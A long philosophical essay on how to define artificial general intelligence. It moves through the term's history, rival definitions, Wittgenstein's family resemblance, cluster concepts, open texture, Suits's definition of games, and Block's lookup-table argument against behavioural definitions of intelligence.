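# Defining Artificial General Intelligence: Family Resemblance, Cluster Concepts and the Role of Judgement

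## Intelligence, general intelligence and AGI: what is to be defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle many kinds of problem, as a person can, whereas a chess program handles only one. People disagree about how broad and how strong that ability has to be. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports that Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, had been using the same model and thought it still lacked a creative spark.

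Some of this disagreement concerns what Astra can do. The rest concerns the word, and no further testing of Astra will remove it.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could "replace human brains" in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

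A second group came up with the phrase independently a few years later. Goertzel gives a first-hand account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). In "2002 or so", he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

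Goertzel's dates seem mostly accurate, but he dates the book to 2005, while the published volume is dated 2007. A Chinese retelling, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), dates the start of the discussion to 2001 and the group's choice of name to 2002. It also names Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky as participants. This source is second-hand, and the date probably can't be fixed more exactly than Goertzel's "or so".

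The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for nearly the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", is a disparaging name for systems such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "AGI" also recalled the general factor, or g, which summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel saw this as a strength, though whether a machine's abilities correlate as people's do is a separate question.

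The name "AGI" mainly marked a contrast with narrow AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess, and lost sight of its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. It divided her colleagues into those pursuing the real goal and those supposedly wasting their time, although much of the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

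Combining narrow programs does not obviously produce a general one. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical team that combines the best narrow programs of the day into one "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Many people have a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The Kludge AI would still not count as general, because nothing in its construction guarantees that it could handle fairly arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

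### Four families of definitions

Most current definitions belong to one of four families. Some compare a system with people, task by task. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common informal idea of a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, it concludes that such systems already exist.

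Other definitions centre on learning and give more weight to what a system can learn than to what it can already do. Goertzel (2007) described an AGI system as one with the capacity to reflect on itself and "to creatively learn and adapt". The AI researcher François Chollet's later work on how efficiently a system acquires new skills also takes this approach.

A definition may instead list abilities and require all or most of them. Marvin Minsky gave such a list in 1970, according to Scientific American, when he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In March 2026, according to Huxiu, Google DeepMind divided cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, to compare a system with ordinary people on each.

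The last kind of definition is based on work. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which a program passes if it has the potential to automate economically important jobs. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work".

The same person or system can pass under one family of definitions and fail under another. A bright four-year-old learns new things all day but could not hold down a job. MIRI's kludge, with enough components, might do a lot of paid work without learning anything from it.

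Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), think that the learning family of definitions has the better claim to the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that later writers weakened this meaning by substituting benchmark scores or economic output. That fairly describes how Goertzel's circle talked about AGI, but economic definitions also appeared early. Gubrud's definition, the oldest of all, is largely about replacing people in industrial and military work. Nilsson published his employment test for what he called "human-level AI" in 2005, two years before the book that made "AGI" known.

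### Reporting, stipulating and refining

How much the history matters depends on what a definition is for. A dictionary maker reports how speakers use a word, and the report can be true or false. Someone who writes "by this I mean", as Gubrud did, stipulates a use, which readers may find handy or awkward but not false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint about redefinition is a claim about usage, so old texts can be evidence for or against it, but they cannot refute someone who openly proposes a new use.

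The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for something between reporting a word's existing meaning and stipulating a new one: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, for a purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he said a good replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, have exact rules of use, and be fruitful, meaning that many general statements hold of the things it picks out. Simplicity matters only when choosing between concepts that meet these requirements equally well. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday use. Zoologists departed from this usage, but not arbitrarily, since excluding whales let them say far more about the animals that remained.

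An explication of AGI therefore needs a purpose, and regulators, investors and psychologists have different purposes. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations that say they are building AGI, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. If they are right, there is good reason to ask who gains from a proposed definition, but a better definition may still be possible. Work on a subject also doesn't have to wait for a definition. MIRI points out that people made progress with numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either.

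### Classical and operational definitions

One way to make a term exact is to give it a classical definition, which states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A single clear counterexample refutes such a definition. For example, a triangle is defined as a closed plane figure with three straight sides, so a figure is a triangle if and only if it has all of those features.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argued against Chen and colleagues' definition using the example of a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for every possible input. In principle, he wrote, a large enough table could handle any task that runs through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it in the least intelligent. A counterexample is the right kind of argument against a classical definition. But Chen and colleagues offer their formula as an informal starting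 point and treat no single test as definitive, so it is less clear that one counterexample refutes it. Some concepts may also have no classical definition, and their members may share only overlapping similarities, a pattern Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance.

An operational definition replaces a set of conditions with a test, and whatever passes the test counts. MIRI discusses four such tests for AGI, in what seems to be rising order of difficulty. The first is a version of Alan Turing's imitation test, in which a program must convince half the judges that it is human during a thirty-minute conversation with sound and pictures. In the second, a robot must go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. In the third, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as the other students do, and get its degree. The fourth is Nilsson's employment test, which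 MIRI suggests turning into a series of vocational exams, one for each important job. MIRI admits that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

A procedure is attractive because anyone can check the result, but a machine may pass in a way that nobody anticipated. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned, in a passage MIRI quotes, that there might be some trick as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no sign of one. Fast search through enormous numbers of positions turned out to be such a trick. Computers overtook the best human players, and people stopped using chess as a test for general intelligence.

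A procedure also needs to be specified in more detail than its designers tend to expect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must discover the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society, the model Astra scored 62.7% through the standard software connection and 99.9% through one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra would therefore meet the criterion "scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" through the second connection but not the first. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, also warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

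### Vagueness and borderline cases

A definition can be sensible and still be vague, meaning that there are borderline cases to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Bald" is the standard example, because no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. "Almost all cognitive tasks" is vague in two ways, because someone must decide how many tasks are enough and how well the system has to do them.

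In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". A paradigm case is an example that any acceptable account must classify correctly. Theirs are human beings, who have general intelligence, and the pocket calculator, which does not. It seems right that we can be certain about cases far from a vague boundary, but this gives little help in classifying a system close to it.

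Ambiguity differs from vagueness, which is an unclear boundary around a single meaning. "AGI" is ambiguous because the four families give it different meanings, and making the definitions within one family more precise will not settle which family to use. People who mean different things by the word could keep arguing about whether AGI has arrived, whatever the machines did. Huxiu overlooks this when it treats the dispute over Astra as evidence that AGI has not arrived, on the ground that a real arrival would end the argument.

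### Intelligence, generality and level

The question "Is this AGI?" combines three others: what intelligence is, what makes it general, and how much of it is enough to count as AGI. People who seem to contradict one another are often answering different questions.

Maudlin disagrees with Chen and colleagues about intelligence itself, and agreeing on every test score might not settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, as people do with one another. Maudlin replies that when we credit a stranger with intelligence, we also rely on knowing that the stranger has a human brain, and that what we know about how a computer produced its answers is just as relevant.

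The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to the word "general". "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Goertzel grants that no real system will be totally general but holds that some are more general than others. That comparison is enough for most purposes, but it does not quite answer the point about trade-offs, since two systems may each be able to do things the other cannot, and then neither is simply more general.

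Musser treats generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, the level of ability required for AGI could be quite low. "We got AGI when we started to have language," says Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Others require so much ability that AGI becomes hard to distinguish from superintelligence, or they also require consciousness. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

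### Seven test cases

The calculator is a useful test case because it is so easy to classify. Any account on which it has general intelligence is mistaken. A chess program is nearly as easy to classify now, but it was not in 1958, and it shows how an activity can seem to need the whole mind until someone mechanises it. The giant lookup table is hypothetical and is defined as performing well across a wide range of tasks, so anyone who denies that it is intelligent must explain what it lacks.

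Children and animals also complicate the definition of intelligence. A young child knows little and would fail every vocational exam, yet few people would deny that the child is intelligent. A chimpanzee makes and uses tools but has no human language. An octopus solves problems with a body and brain very unlike a primate's. It is a mollusc whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and much of its nervous system is in its arms. These animals show the problem with anthropocentrism, which treats human abilities or ways of thinking as the standard without a reason.

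The seventh case is a frontier AI model of 2026, such as Astra. The AGI Society lists Astra's results as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. All three questions are open in this case. Maudlin regards large language models as unintelligent systems with generally good outputs. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Brockman thinks the level is already high enough.

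## Family resemblance and cluster accounts of concepts

Anyone who looks for conditions that everything with a certain name must meet assumes that such conditions exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary words have no such conditions, and that people use those words perfectly well without them. His main example, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is the word "game".

### Wittgenstein on games

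In section 65 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein raises the objection that he has described many small "language-games", such as a builder calling for slabs, without saying what makes them all language. He admits this and answers that these activities have no single thing in common, but are related to one another in many ways, and that we call them all "language" because of these relations.

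Wittgenstein asks the reader to consider board games, card games, ball games and athletic games, and to "look and see" whether they have anything in common rather than assume they must because they are all called games. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Patience is played alone, so it involves no competition between players. It is doubtful whether noughts and crosses is entertaining. Chess and tennis require very different kinds of skill, and singing and dancing games are amusing but lack most of the other features.

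The reader finds a network of overlapping similarities. Wittgenstein compares it to the way build, eye colour, gait and temperament recur across a family. He also compares it to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres even though no single fibre runs its whole length. Numbers are another of his examples. People call something new a number because it is directly related to some things already called numbers, and through them indirectly related to the rest.

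A survey of games cannot prove that they have no common feature, and finding one would refute that conclusion. But the survey does remove a bad reason for expecting a common feature, which is the assumption that people must know one to use the word "game". People learn the word from examples, use it and correct one another's use of it without needing to know a feature that all games share.

Wittgenstein then says that nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept of a game, though anyone can draw one for a special purpose. People measured lengths in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres, and the definition helps only those who need that much precision. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to a region and held that a region without clear boundaries is not a region at all. Wittgenstein replies that someone standing in a city square can point and say "Stay roughly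 here", and the instruction is useful even though it sets no exact boundary.

A purpose can also exclude a case that no definition excludes. If someone asks me to show the children a game and I teach them to gamble with dice, he may fairly complain that he didn't mean that sort of game, even if he hadn't thought of dice when he asked. Wittgenstein still allows for definitions. He accepts that one can use "number" with rigid limits, and *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* argues that he opposed only the assumption that every definition has to state an essence.

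### Chains, clusters and mechanisms

Writers use the phrase "family resemblance" for at least three accounts of what makes something a member of a category, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

On the chain account, a thing falls under a concept because it resembles something that already does. Wittgenstein's thread and his remark about numbers suggest this reading. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) gives a minimal example with three items. The first has features a and b, the second has b and c, and the third has c and d. The first and third have no features in common, but the second connects them because it shares one with each.

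Whether a cluster concept applies to a thing depends on which features from a list the thing has. The philosopher of art Berys Gaut gave the best-known statement of the idea in *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000), and Helliwell's *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* sets out its conditions. The concept applies to anything that has all the features, and it can also apply to a thing that has only some of them. No feature is individually necessary, but the features are "disjunctively necessary", meaning that whatever falls under the concept must have at least some of them.

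Gaut's list for art includes expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging and being the product of great skill. As Fokt explains, Gaut took the properties that ordinary judgement counts towards something's being art, rather than deriving them from a grand theory. Fokt also notes an exception, since Gaut requires every artwork to be an artefact, a thing that somebody made. That is a necessary condition, and Helliwell does not regard Gaut's concept of art as a true cluster concept.

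Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, proposed a causal version of the cluster account. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together, much as homeostasis keeps a body's temperature steady. Species are the standard example. Blackbirds share a body plan, a song and a diet because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and face similar environmental pressures. An albino blackbird lacks one of the usual traits but is still a blackbird. A biologist who has observed a few of the traits can predict the others with some confidence because the mechanisms link them. Gaut's account doesn't require such mechanisms, and it could be true even if skill and emotional expression occurred together no more often than chance.

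Boyd's theory is therefore mainly about how properties go together in the world, whereas Gaut's is about when a concept applies. Blackbirds would form a homeostatic cluster even if nobody had ever named them. Amanpour and Ghojogh conflate the two ideas when they cite Boyd in support of a family-resemblance view of species. The popular version of Boyd's theory identifies natural kinds (categories such as gold that exist whether or not anyone classifies things) with homeostatic clusters. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that this version differs from Boyd's own. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory neglects many kinds that scientists recognise.

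### An example with six features

A made-up category shows how the accounts differ. Suppose there are six features, a to f, and a thing belongs if it has at least four of them. Things with {a,b,c,d}, {c,d,e,f} and {a,b,e,f} all belong, though no feature is common to all three. A thing with only {a,b,c} does not belong.

Each member lacks at most two of the six features, so any two members share at least two. Three members can lack all six between them, as they do here, which leaves no feature common to all three. If the rule required only three features, something with {a,b,c} and something with {d,e,f} would both be members despite having nothing in common, a possibility that Fokt points out in Gaut's account. Gaut's account is looser than any such rule because he sets no number and does not require every feature to count equally.

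Under a rule that requires at least four of the six features a to f, something can resemble a member without being one. {a,b,c} is not a member, although it shares three features with the member {a,b,c,d}, which shares only two with another member, {c,d,e,f}. If sharing any two features with a member were enough for membership, {a,b,c} and {a,b} would both qualify. So would {e,f,g,h}, which shares two features with {c,d,e,f}, and then {g,h,i,j}, which has none of the original six.

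Boyd's mechanisms affect which combinations of features actually occur. Six features allow 64 combinations, of which 22 satisfy a rule requiring at least four features. Another 20 have exactly three features, and 15 of the 22 have exactly four. If all 64 combinations were equally common, more than half of all things would therefore be one feature away from a different classification. In a tight homeostatic cluster, nearly everything would have five or six of the features, or else one or none, so it would hardly matter whether the rule required three or four.

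### Open texture

The rule classifies all 64 combinations, but people can apply it only if they can tell whether a thing has feature a. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have what he called open texture, meaning that their definitions don't settle how to classify kinds of cases that nobody has thought about.

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss Waismann's examples. Suppose that the cat next door grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. One could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Or suppose that a substance passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Nothing in how people have used the words "cat" and "gold" so far settles whether they apply in these cases.

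Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, and a more accurate rule can remedy vagueness, as when Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows in advance which rule to add. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". Adoption aside, the word caused little difficulty when the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and reared the child. Technology can divide these roles among three women, and it is then fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Speakers can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

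Ben-Yami traces the idea to Wittgenstein and finds Waismann's version less satisfactory, partly because it does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The gold example shows why this distinction matters. On a common view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary gold. Chemists now identify gold by its atomic number, so they could find out whether the odd substance is gold, and people who hesitated over it would just not know the answer, whereas nobody expects a similar discovery to settle who counts as a mother.

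### Which resemblances count

Any two things resemble each other in countless ways. A blackbird and a prime minister, for example, are both heavier than a teaspoon. In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe turned this observation into what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. If every possible set of the 64 combinations of six features counts as a property, then any two different combinations share exactly 2<sup>62</sup> properties. By that count, {a,b,c,d} is no more like {a,b,c} than like a thing with none of the features.

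The reply is that only some resemblances count, and something other than resemblance has to select them. Gaut relies on ordinary judgement and Boyd on causal mechanisms. Purposes can also determine which resemblances count. Shapiro and Roberts note that tomatoes belong with lettuce in a recipe, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. This answers the objection, but the selection of features now provides most of the explanation, and two people with different purposes may select different features without either being confused.

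The chain account is harder to defend, because even well-chosen resemblances can connect anything to anything else in enough steps. Robert Richman objected in 1962 that family resemblance may explain why people extend a term but "does not seem to place any limit on this process". McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, gives the example of looking like someone who looks like Winston Churchill, a description that fits certain breeds of dog and even clouds.

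Amanpour and Ghojogh's algorithm shows how a chain of resemblances can end. It scores the resemblance between neighbouring data points, keeps the links above a threshold and treats every connected group as a family. On points arranged in two spirals, a strict threshold of 0.90 produced many families, 0.70 produced six, and 0.60 recovered the two spirals. A chain can therefore end at a gap between items, but someone has to decide how big the gap must be. The program can set the threshold automatically, but only by using a score that its designers wrote to favour well-separated groups that are not too small. A few new points in the gap could also join the two families into one.

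A defender of Wittgenstein can reply that speakers, unlike the program, stop extending a concept when doing so no longer serves any purpose. Mathematicians extended "number" to fractions and then to irrational numbers because the extensions were useful, but they did not include everything that resembles a number in some respect. This description seems right, but it means that the chain of resemblances does not fix the concept's limit.

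### A common property that nobody can see

Mandelbaum (1965) argues in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts* that visible resemblances do not settle what counts as a game. In one example, someone is turning over cards one at a time, laying them out in piles and moving them about. An observer who knows several kinds of solitaire asks which game it is, and the person replies that they are telling fortunes, not playing a game. In ordinary usage, the observer cannot insist that it is a game, however closely the movements match those of solitaire. Mandelbaum makes the same point with an angry fight that looks like a wrestling match.

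Mandelbaum thinks the metaphor itself should have made it clear that members of a family share something besides their looks. Photographs of strangers may show the same round head and deep-set eyes, but that is a *family* resemblance only if the people are related. Family members share an ancestry, which is not a facial feature. McGinn makes the same point in *Family Resemblance*. For games, the counterpart of ancestry might be a purpose, such as the capacity to absorb players or spectators for no practical end.

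This is a problem for any account that lists only visible features. A cluster account can add purpose and origin to its list, and Gaut's list for art already includes the intention to make a work of art. Mandelbaum does not say that all games must have a property in common, and he agrees that the only way to find out is to look. The common property he suggests would also fit novels and concerts, so it would need some addition to distinguish games from them.

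Other philosophers have suggested that all games are activities, that they occupy space and time, or that they have rules. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, an essay on these sections, dismisses most such suggestions as empty, arguing that nobody can imagine a game without the supposed feature, but is less confident about rules. Even a substantial feature shared by every known member may not be why they have the same name. Renford Bambrough imagined five objects with the features ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE, which have no feature in common. Without ACDE, the other four all have B, but B is not why they have the same name.

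The essay responds with five objects of its own: PQRS, PQRT, PQST, PRST and PQRU. All of them have P, but the list doesn't show whether P is the reason they share a name. To find out, one would have to see whether speakers also used the name for an object that lacked P.

### Suits's definition of a game

Two years after Mandelbaum's paper, Bernard Suits offered a definition of a game in *What Is a Game?* (1967), which he reached by proposing conditions and looking for counterexamples. He first proposed that players choose inefficient means, since racing drivers go round the track when they could cut across the infield. Golf is a counterexample, because a golfer's goal is to get the ball into the holes with a club in as few strokes as possible, and good golfers pursue that goal very efficiently.

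An activity is not a game just because its rules are part of its goal. Someone who tries to save a colleague from a murderer, but refuses to kill the murderer, has a goal of this kind and is not playing. Suits next considered the idea that a player can always set the rules aside for something more important. His counterexample is a driver who runs over a child because leaving the track would mean disqualification, which is monstrous, but the driver is still racing.

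The limit on means remained. A high jumper wants to get over the bar but will not use a ladder or a catapult. Suits's final definition of playing a game is trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules must allow fewer means than would otherwise be available, and the player must accept this limit solely to make the activity possible. In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland quotes the later short version, a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

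Suits thought that Wittgenstein had looked at games but "saw very little" (quoted in Sandis, 2021, *Family Games*). McGinn agrees that Suits's definition of games refutes Wittgenstein, and Thomas Hurka calls Wittgenstein lazy for giving up without seriously attempting a definition. But Ellis (2011), in *On the Concept of a Game*, argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, and *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample* denies that Suits found a feature common to all games.

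Ring-a-ring-a-roses, one of Wittgenstein's own examples, seems to be a problem for Suits's definition, because it is hard to name any goal that the children could reach more efficiently by breaking the rules. A defender of Suits may say that it is really a dance. But then the defender is correcting ordinary usage, which makes the definition an explication in Carnap's sense. It may be a good one, but it would not show that speakers had been following the definition all along. Still, Suits came close to defining "game", much closer than Wittgenstein's readers might have expected, and this is a reason not to conclude from a short search that a word has no definition.

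### Is "at least four of six" a definition?

Every member of the made-up category, and nothing else, has at least four of the features a to f. Having at least four is therefore a necessary and sufficient condition, so the supposed cluster concept has a classical definition. It can be written out as a disjunction (a list joined by "or") of fifteen combinations, starting with "has a, b, c and d, or has a, b, c and e". Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, propose defining art this way, as a disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions. Gaut, answering his critics, conceded that his account could count as a highly disjunctive definition.

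Wittgenstein anticipated the suggestion that games do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties. He replied that this is only playing with a word, and that one might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. He seems to dismiss the suggestion a little too quickly. An exact list of properties with an exact threshold is a perfectly good condition, and it can be useful.

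The cluster account still holds that no single feature on the list is necessary, so a member that lacks feature a is not a counterexample. If membership requires any four features, a critic has to find a thing with four that clearly does not belong, or a thing with three that clearly does. In many real cases, nobody can write out the full disjunction of combinations that suffice. Gaut, for example, allows that some of the properties relevant to art may still be unknown.

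### What the accounts would predict about intelligence

In 1950 Waismann named intelligence, along with truth, time and number, among the interesting concepts that elude explicit definition. Failed attempts at definition are weak evidence that a concept has no definition, as the case of games shows, but we can also check the consequences of each account.

If the concept of intelligence is a chain of resemblances, people call a new thing intelligent because it resembles something they already call intelligent. An octopus and a theorem-proving program might then both count as intelligent while sharing nothing important, as long as other cases connect them. The use of the word would probably drift over the decades, and it might have drifted differently if people had met the cases in a different order.

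If intelligence is a cluster concept, no missing ability disqualifies a candidate by itself. A child who could not hold down a job, a chimpanzee without language and an AI model that forgets each day's work might all qualify, on different grounds. People should be more willing to call something intelligent the more of the relevant features it has, and most confident about the cases with the most features. Eleanor Rosch's experiments on prototypes found a similar pattern with everyday categories such as furniture. The account would be weakened if people withheld the word "intelligent" whenever one particular feature was missing, whatever else was present. It does not settle whether the abilities tend to occur together.

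If intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, the abilities should occur together, at least among people, because of some underlying mechanism, and damage to that mechanism should weaken several abilities at once. This theory is compatible with the cluster account, since the theory is about the abilities and the cluster account is about the word "intelligence". Skill at chess may be a sign of other abilities in a person because the mechanism links them, but engineers can build a chess program without that mechanism, so the same skill may not be a sign of other abilities in a machine. An AI model with very uneven abilities would therefore not refute the theory for human beings, but its scores on a few tests would be a poor guide to its other abilities.

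Intelligent things may instead share a property of the kind Mandelbaum described, one that is not visible in their performance. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument from the giant lookup table, which Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues, depends on something like this idea, because the table gives the right answers but produces them in the wrong way. Anyone who takes this view has to identify the property and show that children, octopuses and any intelligent machines all have it.

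Open texture would matter most for systems unlike anything speakers had in mind when they learned the word "intelligent". Adults who can converse fluently can normally also learn from experience and pursue goals over years. An AI model that could only converse would separate abilities that usually occur together, much as reproductive technology made it possible for a child's genetic mother and birth mother to be different people. Two competent speakers might then agree about everything the model can do and how it works, yet disagree about whether it is intelligent, without either being mistaken. More tests of the model would not settle the disagreement. The speakers would have to decide how to apply the word, or use more than one word, unless intelligence, like gold, has an underlying nature that research can discover.

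## Testing definitions of intelligence against examples and thought experiments

Philosophers test definitions of intelligence as Bernard Suits tested definitions of a game, by proposing a condition, looking for counterexamples and revising the condition. A counterexample can be something unintelligent that meets the condition, which shows that the condition is not sufficient, or something intelligent that fails it, which shows that it is not necessary. Skill at long division is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence, because a pocket calculator has it without being intelligent and a four-year-old is intelligent without having it. The method works only if people are surer about whether the example is intelligent than about whether the definition is correct.

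### From passing a test to replying sensibly

People judge one another's intelligence largely by behaviour, so behaviour is a natural first candidate for defining it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from the proposal that being intelligent is the same thing as passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition the test cannot be wrong, so a machine that failed only because of a faulty cable would not count as intelligent.

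One repair is to define intelligence as a disposition to pass the Turing test, so that a single fluke result doesn't decide whether a machine is intelligent. But this still relies too much on the judges, who can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

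Block therefore removes the judge from the definition and assumes, for the sake of argument, that a sensible reply can be defined without mentioning intelligence. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid have the capacity without the disposition. Under the revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

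### Block's lookup table

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity and, he thinks, no intelligence at all. If the conversation lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and records those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

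When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. A tidier version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

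Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He thinks a machine with its own general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would itself be intelligent, even though people designed it. To show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already includes this distinction, he describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers the trick stops regarding Jones's brilliant play as evidence of his intelligence.

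If this is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Block calls this view psychologism. His argument excludes at least one way of producing behaviour but does not require any particular way. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but process information very differently, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also does not have to define intelligence, just as someone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

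### The reply from impossible size

An obvious reply is that no such table could exist. Block himself supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, works out the size more carefully. If the judge may type up to 500 characters a turn, mostly words from a list of 10,000, there are about 10<sup>367</sup> possible inputs at each turn. Fifty turns would give about 10<sup>18,350</sup> combinations. (McDermott writes 10<sup>17,500</sup>, apparently a slip in the multiplication.)

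In 1981 Block speculated that infinitely divisible matter might have room for the table. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he called the machine impossible but said this was all right because "the point is a conceptual one".

The reply that such a large table could not exist protects the Turing test as evidence of intelligence, but it does not save the behavioural definition. A definition has to hold in every possible case, however remote, so even an impossibly large table can refute it. A weaker claim is that whatever passes the Turing test in the actual world will in fact be intelligent, which is how Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read Turing. A machine that cannot exist does not refute that claim.

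A definition can also take size into account. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a lookup table by dividing the logarithm of the number of entries by the storage they need. A table for every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10<sup>400</sup> entries, so its score would be effectively zero. Block had considered a similar amendment, requiring an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replied that this amendment concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. That seems right, although a limit on resources is a much weaker condition than a requirement to think in a particular way.

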